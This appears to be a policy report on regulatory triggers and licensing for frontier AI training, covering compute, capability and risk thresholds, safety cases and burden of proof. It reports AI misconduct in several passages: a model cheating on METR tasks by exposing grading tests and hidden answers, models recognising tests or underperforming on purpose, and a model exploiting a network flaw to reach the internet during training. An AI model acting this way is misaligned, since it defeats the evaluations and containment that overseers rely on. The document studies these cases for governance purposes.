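*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, compares computation, capabilities and risk estimates as triggers. Computation is easy to measure but only loosely related to harm. Risk is what people care about, but nobody can yet estimate it reliably. Capabilities are easier to measure than risk and more closely related to harm than computation. The paper therefore recommends using computation to pick out models for closer scrutiny and capabilities as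 the main trigger for extra safety measures, including fast ones such as a pause. It says risk estimates should inform decisions without determining them. Since its publication in June 2024, both the computation filter and the capability trigger have come to look less dependable.

### Compute thresholds

A compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations. For a typical language model, a simple formula gives a good approximation:

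training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the short pieces of text it trains on. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

Suppose a developer plans to train a model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens of text. Training would take 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13), or 9.6 × 10^25, operations. Existing laws and bills set thresholds at 10^25 and 10^26 operations, so this model is far above the lower threshold and 4% below the higher one. The developer then adds reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards the model for successful answers. If this adds 10% to the computation, the total rises to 1.056 × 10^26 and the model crosses the higher threshold.

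A compute threshold is well suited to a training licence because the developer can do this calculation before buying any chip time. The run itself passes 10^25 about a tenth of the way through pre-training and 10^26 about two-fifths of the way through reinforcement learning. An official who checked only the pre-training plan would have classed the model as below 10^26.

The developer holds the exact compute figures, but it cannot easily hide a very large training run. Such runs need scarce chips and a great deal of electricity, and regulators can track both (Caputo, 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*). Two auditors with the same records should arrive at nearly the same compute total.

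The count can still overstate or understate how dangerous a model is. A developer can use 10^26 operations on a badly designed model that poses no danger, while a cheaper model can turn out to be very capable. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that reportedly beat GPT-4o on several benchmarks and cost under $6 million to train. Developers can also stay under a threshold on purpose. If the developer in the earlier example cut its training text from 40 trillion to 37 trillion tokens, the total with reinforcement learning would be about 9.8 × 10^25 operations, just under 10^26, and the model would probably be almost as good.

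The larger problem is that developers have found other ways to improve their models. Caputo argues that compute thresholds made sense because capabilities rose fairly predictably with the scale of pre-training. Reasoning models weaken that link because they work through a problem at length before answering, which takes much more computation after training has finished. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter. For the 400-billion-parameter model, a 1,000-token answer takes about 8 × 10^14 operations, while one with 100,000 tokens of reasoning takes a hundred times as many. The longer answer may solve a problem that the shorter one cannot, but the model's training compute is the same in both cases.

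EU law refers to the cumulative computation used for training, and Caputo doubts that this wording can be read to cover run-time computation. In early 2025, when he was writing, some researchers thought that pre-training was running out of good text. He cited an estimate of 300 trillion tokens in the world, against about 15 trillion used for leading models, and acknowledged that others disputed the slowdown. His objection to the thresholds doesn't depend on that dispute, because a count of pre-training operations will miss part of what makes a model dangerous as long as developers can also gain capability through reinforcement learning and run-time reasoning. He recommends that regulators also monitor data, run-time computation and advances in algorithms.

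This counts against using computation to decide on a pause, but much less against using it as a filter for which models developers must test. With a filter, a false alarm only leads to unnecessary tests. A missed model is worse because it may go unexamined. Regulators should therefore set the threshold low and have another way to identify models below it that need testing.

### If-then commitments

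A capability threshold depends on what tests show a model can do. Developers usually attach such thresholds to if-then commitments. A 2024 primer by Holden Karnofsky for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, describes the general form: if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place and will delay deployment or development if they aren't ready.

In Karnofsky's main example, the "if", which he calls a tripwire, is a model's ability to advise a malicious person on weapons of mass destruction so well that the person would have a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic one. Once a model has this ability, its developer may deploy it only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and must store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy the model or even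 keep it. In practice, this probably means pausing development at warning signs, before the model reaches the tripwire.

People who disagree about how soon dangerous models will arrive can accept the same commitment. Someone who expects them next year will expect strict safeguards then, while someone who thinks they will never arrive will expect to pay for little more than some tests. The commitment also links the trigger to the measure, in the European Commission's terms, before anyone knows which model or company will be affected, so there is less room for a new political decision when the results come in.

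Testing for the tripwire is hard. The ideal experiment would give novices a model and basic equipment, ask them to make and release a real weapon, and compare them with a control group that had no model. Nobody can run that experiment, so Karnofsky describes increasingly distant substitutes:

- Novices attempt laboratory tasks that resemble the hardest steps but use a harmless organism.
- Novices get help from a human expert over a messaging service, with the expert playing the part of a future model. The transcripts show where advice matters most, and testers turn them into automated questions.
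- The model answers written questions about biology and chemistry.

Developers mostly use tests of the last kind because they are quick and cheap. These tests are easier than making a weapon, so a model that fails them probably can't guide a novice through the whole process. Passing is much weaker evidence that it can, partly because the model may have memorised similar questions. A developer that treats a pass as crossing the threshold will therefore sometimes act too early, and Karnofsky recommends some early action of this kind as a buffer. The tests can also miss a dangerous model. It may fail only because the testers prompted it badly or gave it too few tools, and a more patient criminal may get better results.

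A capability threshold can take effect as soon as there is a partly trained model to test, which is later than a compute threshold but still before release. The developer controls the model, the tools and most of the results, and outsiders test on terms the developer sets.

### Thresholds in developers' frameworks

Twelve developers had published safety frameworks by December 2025. METR, a US nonprofit that tests AI models, compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found capability thresholds in nine of the frameworks, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. The most common thresholds concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

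OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole engineering process without human help. OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before it deploys a High model, and appropriate security controls while developing one. A Critical model also requires safeguards against the harm itself during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the company was revising the framework.

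The fixed date of 2021 matters because if testers compared each model with the best one already on sale, every new model might add too little to cross the threshold. Koessler and colleagues raise the same concern about risk estimates, where each company could excuse its own recklessness by pointing to the recklessness it expects from its competitors.

Google DeepMind defines its Critical Capability Levels as the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm. In April 2026, Google DeepMind (2025) added another category, Tracked Capability Levels, in some domains.

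Anthropic has moved furthest from the original if-then design. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the company's first policy, in 2023, committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. A rewrite in February 2026 changed this. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, has four thresholds:

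- A model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons.
- A model could replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new ones.
- A model has enough access and autonomy that it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely.
- Models could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

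For each threshold, Anthropic's policy separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally, because if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It can still pause when it sees fit, but a company can do that without a policy. Anthropic also thinks it is too early to specify which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, so the policy instead recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety and that third parties eventually judge whether the argument is adequate.

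This is more candid than a precise test that nobody believes in, but a regulator could not use it as a trigger without deciding what counts as a strong argument. Critics had already complained that capability thresholds were too vague. Pistillo collects their objections, including that reasonable people could disagree about when help with a weapon is "meaningfully improved". The wording OpenAI adopted a few months later still depends on the word "meaningful". Under a better standard, set out in British government guidance, several observers with the same information should agree on whether a model has met the threshold.

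Pistillo proposes replacing broad thresholds with precursory capabilities, the simpler abilities that make up a dangerous capability, and having standards bodies define them for the whole industry. This would give earlier warning and make developers' results comparable. It would also produce more false alarms, since a model may have several of these abilities without being able to combine them.

Regulators have nevertheless followed the ranking that Koessler and colleagues proposed. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires developers to define measurable risk tiers in terms of capabilities, and lets them add risk estimates. It also requires at least one tier that the model has not yet reached.

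### Risk thresholds

A risk threshold is the highest probability of a given harm that is allowed before someone must act. The break-even probability of 0.4% for the hypothetical $2 billion pause was one such threshold. Other industries use them routinely. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. The British nuclear regulator treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 as unacceptable, and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable.

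Koessler and colleagues see advantages in risk thresholds. These are defined in terms of harm, so a model with an impressive but harmless ability does not trigger one. Regulators can apply the same threshold to cyberattacks and biological weapons, and developers can choose the cheapest way of staying below it. A company that has to commit to a figure in advance will also find it harder to decide afterwards that whatever risk it took was acceptable.

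The risk is hard to estimate because there have been few AI disasters to learn from, so assessors depend on risk models and expert opinion. Neither companies nor governments can produce a good estimate alone, because companies know what their AI models can do and how people use them, while governments have the intelligence on terrorists and on weaknesses in society's defences.

Small disagreements about the steps of an attack can also produce a large disagreement about its overall probability. Suppose an attack with a biological weapon requires five steps, and an assessor gives each a 50% chance of success once the previous one has succeeded. The chance of completing all five is about 3%. If a second assessor gives each step a 60% chance, the overall chance is nearly 8%. With a threshold at 5%, the two would reach opposite decisions even though they differed by only ten percentage points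 on each step.

Risk estimates are easy to manipulate. A company that wants to proceed can choose slightly favourable assumptions at each step and still look rigorous. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each step to a separate assessor, which makes the total harder to steer, or having regulators check the estimate, but neither remedy provides the data that the estimates lack.

The choice of threshold is also unsettled. The yearly probability that regulators accept for an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion across industries and countries. The period a threshold covers matters too. Koessler and colleagues note that a twelve-month limit would fit the business cycle but leave out a biological weapon that took several years to develop.

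Their solution is to use risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds. A regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable, then maps how a model could contribute to the harm, and works out which capability would push the risk over the limit. A developer then only has to test for that capability. This keeps the political choice about acceptable risk visible, whereas a threshold based only on capability tends to hide it. But an error in the risk estimate still carries over into the capability threshold, so they want expert judgement to count as well.

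### When the test cannot give an answer

Koessler and colleagues prefer capability thresholds partly because they consider test results much less uncertain than risk estimates. METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol showed how uncertain test results can be.

METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. Testers estimate it by giving the model software tasks that take skilled people anywhere from minutes to many hours. METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January 2026, but only 31 of them take a person eight hours or more.

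GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same setup. METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would grade it. In another it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

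| How METR scored the cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes 270 hours as nearly seven working weeks. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

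If a law required a pause for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be well below the threshold under METR's standard method. It would be above the threshold if the testers excluded the attempts in which it cheated or counted them as successes. Whether the law required a pause would therefore depend on a scoring convention that few legislators would think to specify.

The right scoring method depends on the danger being assessed. If the concern is whether a model can do research unaided, a stolen answer is little evidence that it can. If the concern is cyberattacks, breaking into the grading system is itself a worrying ability, and scoring it as plain failure discards useful evidence. A regulator should therefore settle on a scoring method for each danger before testing starts, when nobody knows which method will favour the developer.

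METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in capabilities. That may well be right, but capability tests were supposed to reduce the need for this kind of expert judgement. OpenAI, which supplied part of the evidence, also had to approve METR's published report, although METR understood the review as a check for confidential material and did not change its conclusions as a result.

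Models that recognise tests could cause a worse failure than cheating, which at least left traces that METR could find. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment, and Anthropic's policy warns that models may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". A model that detects a test could behave well or perform badly on purpose until the test is over. METR took some reassurance from how open the misbehaviour was, and warned that a future model with fewer visible faults might be more worrying because it might have learned to avoid detection.

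In the earlier example, a delay for testing was worthwhile only if the test caught more than about 41% of dangerous models. Models that can hide their abilities reduce the share it catches without anyone noticing. So a high score is fairly good evidence that a model has a capability, but a low score is weaker evidence that it doesn't, and that evidence will get weaker as models improve.

### Incidents

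An incident is something that has already gone wrong, such as a break-in, an escape from a test environment or a near miss. Using one as a trigger requires no theory about what a model might do. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model in training used a network configuration flaw to get limited internet access. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家, in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, reported that OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

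As that case shows, incidents can occur before release, now that developers train models to use tools and take actions. But an incident trigger takes effect only after an incident has happened. Such a trigger is acceptable when small accidents usually precede large ones, as in aviation, but useless if the first serious incident is a catastrophe.

A clean record is also weak evidence of safety. If a developer completes 100 training runs without an incident, it can conclude with 95% confidence only that the chance of an incident is below about 3% per run. This bound assumes that the next run resembles the previous ones, but the next model will usually be more capable. An incident can also be a false alarm. A minor escape may result from an engineer's careless network setup and reveal little about the model, so a rule that imposed a long pause after every incident would sometimes halt development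 over a fault that has little to do with the model.

The developer normally learns of an incident first, unless it harms someone outside the company, so it has a reason to monitor less closely or to describe the incident in milder terms. Reporting duties help only if the company looks for incidents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the detection, investigation and external reporting of critical safety incidents, but outsiders still depend on the company's own monitoring.

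Testers have begun to give incidents more weight. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that developers share evidence about internal incidents, whether their AI agents could get away with serious harm, and how much automation is speeding up their research. METR also asks whether training may be suppressing signs of worse behaviour. If a developer trains a model to stop producing visible incidents, the incident count will fall whether or not the model has become safer.

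### Failure to rule a danger out

A capability threshold triggers action when someone shows that a model is dangerous enough to require it. The alternative is to act when the developer cannot show that the model isn't that dangerous. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed 25 days later that the model met the threshold, so in this case a trigger based on doubt gave more than three weeks' extra warning.

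Anthropic had used the same kind of trigger for a milder measure. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI research threshold then in force, but acknowledged that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It had already promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it published one for Claude Opus 4.6. Doubt about whether a model is safe can easily justify requiring a written report, but a pause would need stronger grounds.

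Failure to rule out a danger is the trigger closest to what the European Commission meant by precaution, since its guidance applies when a scientific evaluation leaves the risk undetermined. This trigger also works better when tests are unreliable. METR's range of 11.3 to over 270 hours doesn't settle whether the model has crossed a capability threshold of 40 hours. But if the developer must show that the model's time horizon is below 40 hours, the same range is enough to conclude that the developer has not done so.

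This trigger could remain in effect indefinitely. Before training there is no model to examine, and a rule that demanded certainty would be Kaivanto's "super-strong" precaution, which amounts to a ban. A usable rule has to name the capability in question and set a standard of proof. For instance, it might require that independent testers with full access and a fixed amount of time fail to get the model to complete a specified task.

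Even with such a standard, a harmless model may set off the trigger because the available tests are too crude to show that it is safe. A dangerous model may also pass by hiding its abilities. A developer that judges its own evidence can declare itself satisfied too easily, so the incentive to test that Arcuri described depends on someone else judging the evidence.

Developers are moving partway towards this arrangement. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to employee use, and again before release. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. But the reviews are internal, so the company still decides whether its own argument is good enough.

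### The five triggers compared

The ratings below are rough, and they assume that a developer runs its own tests unless a regulator requires otherwise.

| Trigger | Earliness | Objectivity | Ease of gaming | Link to actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Before training, from the developer's plans | High, if the rule states which operations count | Fairly easy: trim the run or rely on run-time reasoning | Weak |
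| Capability threshold | During training, once testers have a partly trained model | Medium: depends on definitions and scoring | Medium: weak testing, or a model that recognises tests | Medium: attackers and defences matter too |
| Risk threshold | Before training as a forecast, but more credible after capability tests | Low: depends heavily on expert judgement | Easy: choose favourable assumptions | Strong in principle, but only as good as the estimate |
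| Incident | After something has gone wrong, possibly during training | High for the event, lower for its cause | Medium: monitor less or play it down | Strong for harms that have happened, weak for unprecedented ones |
| Failure to rule a danger out | At any stage, often before a capability threshold | Low, unless the rule sets a standard of proof | Easy if the developer is the judge, harder if an outsider is | Medium: reflects poor tests as well as real danger |

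## What rules should follow a trigger, and how can they be staged?

A compute threshold can take effect before training, but it indicates little about how dangerous a model will be. Capability tests indicate more but can't be run until there is a model to test. A government can use both by responding in stages, asking for information early and saving burdensome measures until a model can be tested. Licensing designs for frontier AI do this by splitting one large permission into several smaller ones.

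### What a licence would contain

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) set out an early design with a process for setting safety standards, enough reporting for regulators to see what developers are doing, and a way to make developers comply. Its 24 contributors came from universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not all of them endorsed every claim. A licence lets the government refuse permission in advance, rather than fine a developer after it breaks a standard.

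The simplest licence covers only wide release. Anderljung and colleagues thought this might be inadequate for models capable of large-scale harm, because thieves can steal a model before release, and staff and contractors use it long before the public does. A company might also never release a model and instead sell things it invents with it. They therefore suggested adding a licence for development. US regulators already have similar rules in other fields. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate for test flights, and holders of dangerous pathogens must register, follow handling rules and accept inspections.

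A licence can cover a company or a particular training run. Licensing the company means fewer applications, which suits a developer that runs many experiments. But a company's good record is weak evidence that a model far more capable than its previous ones will be safe. A regime could license companies for their security and staff procedures and separately approve the few largest runs.

Together with *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, the 2023 design suggests six elements for a training licence:

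- Notice: the developer tells the government about a large run before starting it.
- Risk assessment: the developer sets out the capabilities and dangers it expects, and how it will test for them.
- Security: the developer protects the weights against thieves, including its own staff.
- Outside testing: independent specialists examine the model and can dispute the developer's findings.
- Monitoring: the developer reports incidents, and auditors check how data centres use their chips.
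- Suspension: the regulator can stop a run or withdraw a permission.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation* would tighten these duties gradually, moving from notice to prior approval. The risk assessment could become a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, and the run should not go ahead unless regulators were assured that the risks were low enough. Developers would have to meet binding security standards rather than only describe their security. The proposal measures these standards against five levels defined by RAND, a US research organisation. In 2024 it judged that no AI company had reached the third level, which is meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees.

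The proposal also describes how an auditor could detect secret runs by sending cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A late answer may mean that the chip is busy with an undeclared run, but it doesn't reveal the content of the computation. Governments could make access to advanced chips conditional on joining the scheme. The scheme assumes that the most dangerous models will continue to need enormous amounts of computation. According to the proposal, large improvements in algorithms, or in training across scattered data centres, would make the scheme much less attractive.

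In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues thought that licensing the models available then might burden developers more than the risk justified. They would require licences only for the highest-risk activities, where evidence points to possible large-scale harm and other regulation looks inadequate. Hasty rules could become outdated, slow safety research and entrench the largest companies, and a regulator without expertise could come to serve the firms it regulates.

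Some of those firms now want binding rules. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed treating frontier models like airliners, with technical tests, audits and a power to block or reverse a release. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) extended the idea to training. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, companies would have to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally. *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), from the Greek technology outlet InfoCom, adds that state agencies or licensed third parties would do the testing, and that training could be blocked if capabilities passed certain limits without matching safeguards.

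A power to block is weaker than a licence because the developer may proceed until somebody uses that power. Large companies can gain from rules that smaller rivals struggle to meet, so support from large companies is poor evidence that the rules are well designed. Anderljung and colleagues suggested subsidies for small developers and a waiting period before former officials can work for the companies they regulated.

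### Safety cases

The structured argument in these proposals is a safety case, a method that *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies it to development as well as deployment. That paper takes "safe enough" to mean that the system poses no unacceptable risk, so somebody has to choose the level of protection before a developer can finish the case.

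In a safety case, a developer breaks a main claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. For a reinforcement learning run, the main claim might be that the model will not cause serious harm outside its test environment. The developer could support it by arguing that the environment keeps the model off the internet, that monitors detect attempts to escape, and that staff can stop the run in time.

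Suppose each of these three protections fails one time in ten in trials. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in 1,000 attempts. But a model that can evade the monitors may also be able to find the gap in the network. If there is a 2% chance of a shared weakness that defeats all three, the chance of total failure is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 2.1%, roughly 21 times as high as if the failures were independent. A list of test results would show only the three 10% failure rates. In a safety case, the developer also has to explain why the protections would not fail together, and a reviewer can challenge that explanation.

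In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". The company wants this documentation to become a full safety case eventually, but calls that goal an "aspirational north star" because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

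The accompanying guidelines are more concrete. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, should review each case, and that any one of them should be able to veto the run. The managers in charge of a run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers should track how often models recognise when they are being tested, block a run if this exceeds a set limit, and keep records that nobody can alter.

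This is a real but narrow change in what a developer expects of itself. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not internal or external deployment, and pre-training may already have produced a capable model by the time they apply. Every manager with a veto works for the company, which loses money when a run stops. Individual vetoes protect against one manager's optimism, but not against an assumption that all the managers share.

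### Who has to prove what

When tests settle nothing, a model goes ahead if the government bears the burden of proof and waits if the developer bears it.

The size of the difference depends on how often tests are inconclusive. In a hypothetical set of 100 proposed runs, five would be dangerous. Tests clear 60 safe runs, identify two of the dangerous ones, and are inconclusive for the other 38, three of which are dangerous.

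| | Runs that go ahead | Dangerous runs that go ahead | Safe runs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government must show danger | 98 | 3 | 0 |
| Developer must show safety | 60 | 0 | 35 |

Moving the burden of proof to the developer prevents three dangerous runs and blocks 35 safe ones. This is worthwhile if a dangerous run does more than about 12 times as much harm as a safe run does good. The ratio would be far higher for a possible pandemic, but it might fall below 12 for misuse of a slightly better chatbot. Better tests would leave fewer runs undecided, so it would matter less who bears the burden.

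The move also changes who pays for the tests and who suffers from a delay. It gives the developer the testing incentive that Arcuri described, but also a reason to present the evidence selectively, so the arrangement needs a reviewer who can run different tests.

Companies have begun to accept the burden in principle. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposes that frontier developers test for catastrophic risks, show how they have reduced them, publish the findings and answer to an agency with authority to act. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI calls for developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before their models pass successive capability thresholds, and accepts that applying shared standards will "inevitably require some degree of judgment".

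A law would still have to say how strong the demonstration must be. One workable approach is to split the burden of proof between the regulator and the developer. The regulator would first present evidence of a plausible route to serious harm, such as test results suggesting that the model could help someone build a weapon. The developer would then have to show that its safeguards block that route. The developer would not have to refute every imaginable danger, and the regulator would not have to prove that a catastrophe would happen.

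### Detailed rules and broad principles

A licence condition can require a precise action (a rule) or state a goal (a principle). *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares the two. "Frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" is a principle, while a requirement to evaluate models using a specified protocol is a rule. Rules give developers certainty and are easier to enforce, but they become outdated quickly and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better to new circumstances but create uncertainty for developers and more work for regulators.

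Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mainly with principles, with close oversight by regulators and third parties, and moving towards rules as knowledge improves. Their advice rests on seven assumptions, including that safety practices are immature and that developers know best how to improve them but lack incentives that match the public interest. The most debatable is that regulators with limited expertise can judge whether a company's practices are adequate without being able to write good detailed rules. This seems plausible if the regulator can hire specialists and inspect the company, but much less so if it receives only a written summary. That may be why they also urge governments to build regulatory capacity quickly.

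Parts of a licence can differ in how much they rely on rules, and response times suit rules well. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious behaviour. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A regulator could copy that rule almost unchanged, because an inspector with the logs can check whether staff followed it. The monitoring this requires adds an estimated 20% to the inference computation it covers.

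A principle works better than a specific rule for judging whether a model is well enough aligned, meaning that it reliably acts as its developers intend. If a law fixed a particular alignment test, developers would train models to do well on it, and scores could improve without any improvement in behaviour.

A power to suspend training needs both broad and specific provisions. The grounds for suspension may have to stay broad, since nobody can list every future danger. But a legislature can settle the procedure in advance by specifying who may suspend a run, for how long, what the developer must submit and who hears an appeal.

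### Fixed limits and reasonable effort

A fixed limit on risk, such as a maximum chance of catastrophe per run, is a rule about outcomes. British safety law also uses a standard of effort, which requires operators to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable". They must adopt a precaution unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

Suppose a training run has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion loss, for an expected loss of $100 million. Better containment would cost $30 million and halve the risk. A further upgrade would cost $300 million and halve it again. The containment is worth buying because it removes $50 million of expected loss. The upgrade would remove only another $25 million, a twelfth of its cost, so the developer could probably refuse it as grossly disproportionate.

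Under a fixed limit of one in 1,000, the developer could start without either upgrade. It could not start even with both if the limit were one in 100,000, because they would reduce the risk only to one in 40,000. The effort standard gives the same answer whatever limit the government chose. That consistency is also a weakness, because the standard permits a risk that people may find intolerable if no affordable precaution exists. British regulators therefore combine it with a ceiling on risk, above which the activity must stop except in exceptional circumstances.

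The effort standard is practical for frontier AI because assessors who disagree by a factor of 100 about the chance of catastrophe can still agree that a developer left out a cheap safeguard that its competitors use. The duty also grows as researchers invent better safeguards. Like the break-even rule, the standard works less well for extinction risks, because almost any expense looks proportionate to preventing extinction. The most sensible combination is probably a risk ceiling that society chooses and a duty of reasonable effort for every run below it. Exceeding the ceiling would justify refusing a licence.

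### A ladder of measures

Proportionality calls for the mildest measure that achieves the chosen level of protection. For a frontier model, the measures form a rough ladder:

| Measure | What would justify going this far |
|---|---|
| Notice of a large run | Enough computation to produce a frontier model |
| Risk assessment and outside tests | A plausible route to serious harm |
| Security and monitoring conditions | Tests that show a dangerous capability or cannot rule one out |
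| Limits on internal use | Harm that could begin inside the company |
| No release | Safeguards that fail against determined users |
| Pause in training | Harm that could occur during training, or weights that the developer cannot protect |
| Ban on a class of models | No available safeguard or evidence that would bring the risk within the limit |

Each move to a stricter rule needs a reason why milder ones would fail, and a frightening capability is not enough by itself. If a model can design cyberattacks but the developer can contain it, conditions on security and release may protect people as well as a pause would. The case for stopping training is much stronger if the model keeps escaping its test environment, because blocking its release would then do little good.

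The order is only approximate. A limit on internal use may set a company back more than a delayed release would if the company relies on the model for its own research. Amodei's November proposal includes such a limit, a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to help develop its successors. He wants to keep people involved as AI takes over more AI research. According to InfoCom, Anthropic plans to try a voluntary wait of 14 days. That is long enough to run a set of automated tests but probably too short to study how the model behaves over weeks of work.

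A government may also skip steps when the harm would be irreversible. A regulator that knows a developer is about to publish dangerous model weights has no reason to try a reporting duty first. The value of waiting is also a reason to return to a less strict rule once a restriction has produced reassuring evidence, because the restriction has then served its purpose.

Developers can prepare better if they know beforehand the sequence of rules that will follow a trigger. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, points out that companies control their own releases but have few plans for responding together when prevention fails. He proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud companies and government agencies would file what they would do in given scenarios. A company might also post a bond and lose it if it failed to act as promised. This would make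 it harder for a company to announce a pause policy and then exempt itself when the trigger arrives.

### One run through four gates

Gates apply the ladder over the life of a single model. At each gate, someone examines the evidence and decides whether the developer may take the next step. OpenAI's internal safety reviews already work this way. The company relies more on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is less sure how the model will behave, and it now holds that frontier models should be trained without live internet access. Its safety group may review the decisions, and a committee of its foundation's board oversees them. Under a licence, outsiders would make some of those decisions.

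A hypothetical developer in a country that licenses training runs above 10^26 operations plans to train a model with one trillion parameters on 40 trillion tokens. Pre-training takes 6 × 10^12 × 4 × 10^13 = 2.4 × 10^26 operations, and reinforcement learning adds 0.6 × 10^26, for a total of 3 × 10^26. With 100,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the run takes about 87 days. It passes 10^26 operations after 29 days and finishes pre-training after 69.

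| Gate | Evidence due | Who decides | Default if evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Compute plan, forecast from smaller models, risk assessment, security audit | Licensing authority | The run does not start |
| Checkpoints at 10^26, after pre-training and halfway through reinforcement learning | Capability tests, incident records, comparison with the forecast | Outside testers may stop the run, and the authority decides on a restart | The developer saves the model and stops |
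| Before internal use | Safety case for each kind of use, tests of the monitoring | Authority for AI research, company safety board for ordinary work | The model stays in the test environment |
| Before release | Outside tests of the safeguards, plan for withdrawing the model | Licensing authority | The model stays unreleased |

The developer's application includes a forecast, based on smaller models, that the finished model will answer between 50% and 70% of a set of hard biology questions. The forecast looks reasonable, but during the security audit a hired team copies a dummy file from the place where the weights will be stored. The authority withholds the licence for six weeks while the developer fixes the gap. If the chips cost $2 an hour each and stood idle throughout, the delay would cost about $200 million, but the developer can use many of them for other work.

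Training begins, and the model passes its first checkpoint. After pre-training, it answers 80% of the biology questions. No evidence is missing, so the default does not apply, but the forecast behind the licence was wrong, so the outside testers stop the run. They find that the model gives better advice than expected on one step of making a pathogen and poor advice on the others. After ten days, the authority allows reinforcement learning to start, with an extra checkpoint and no biology tasks. The developer has saved the weights, so it loses time but no work.

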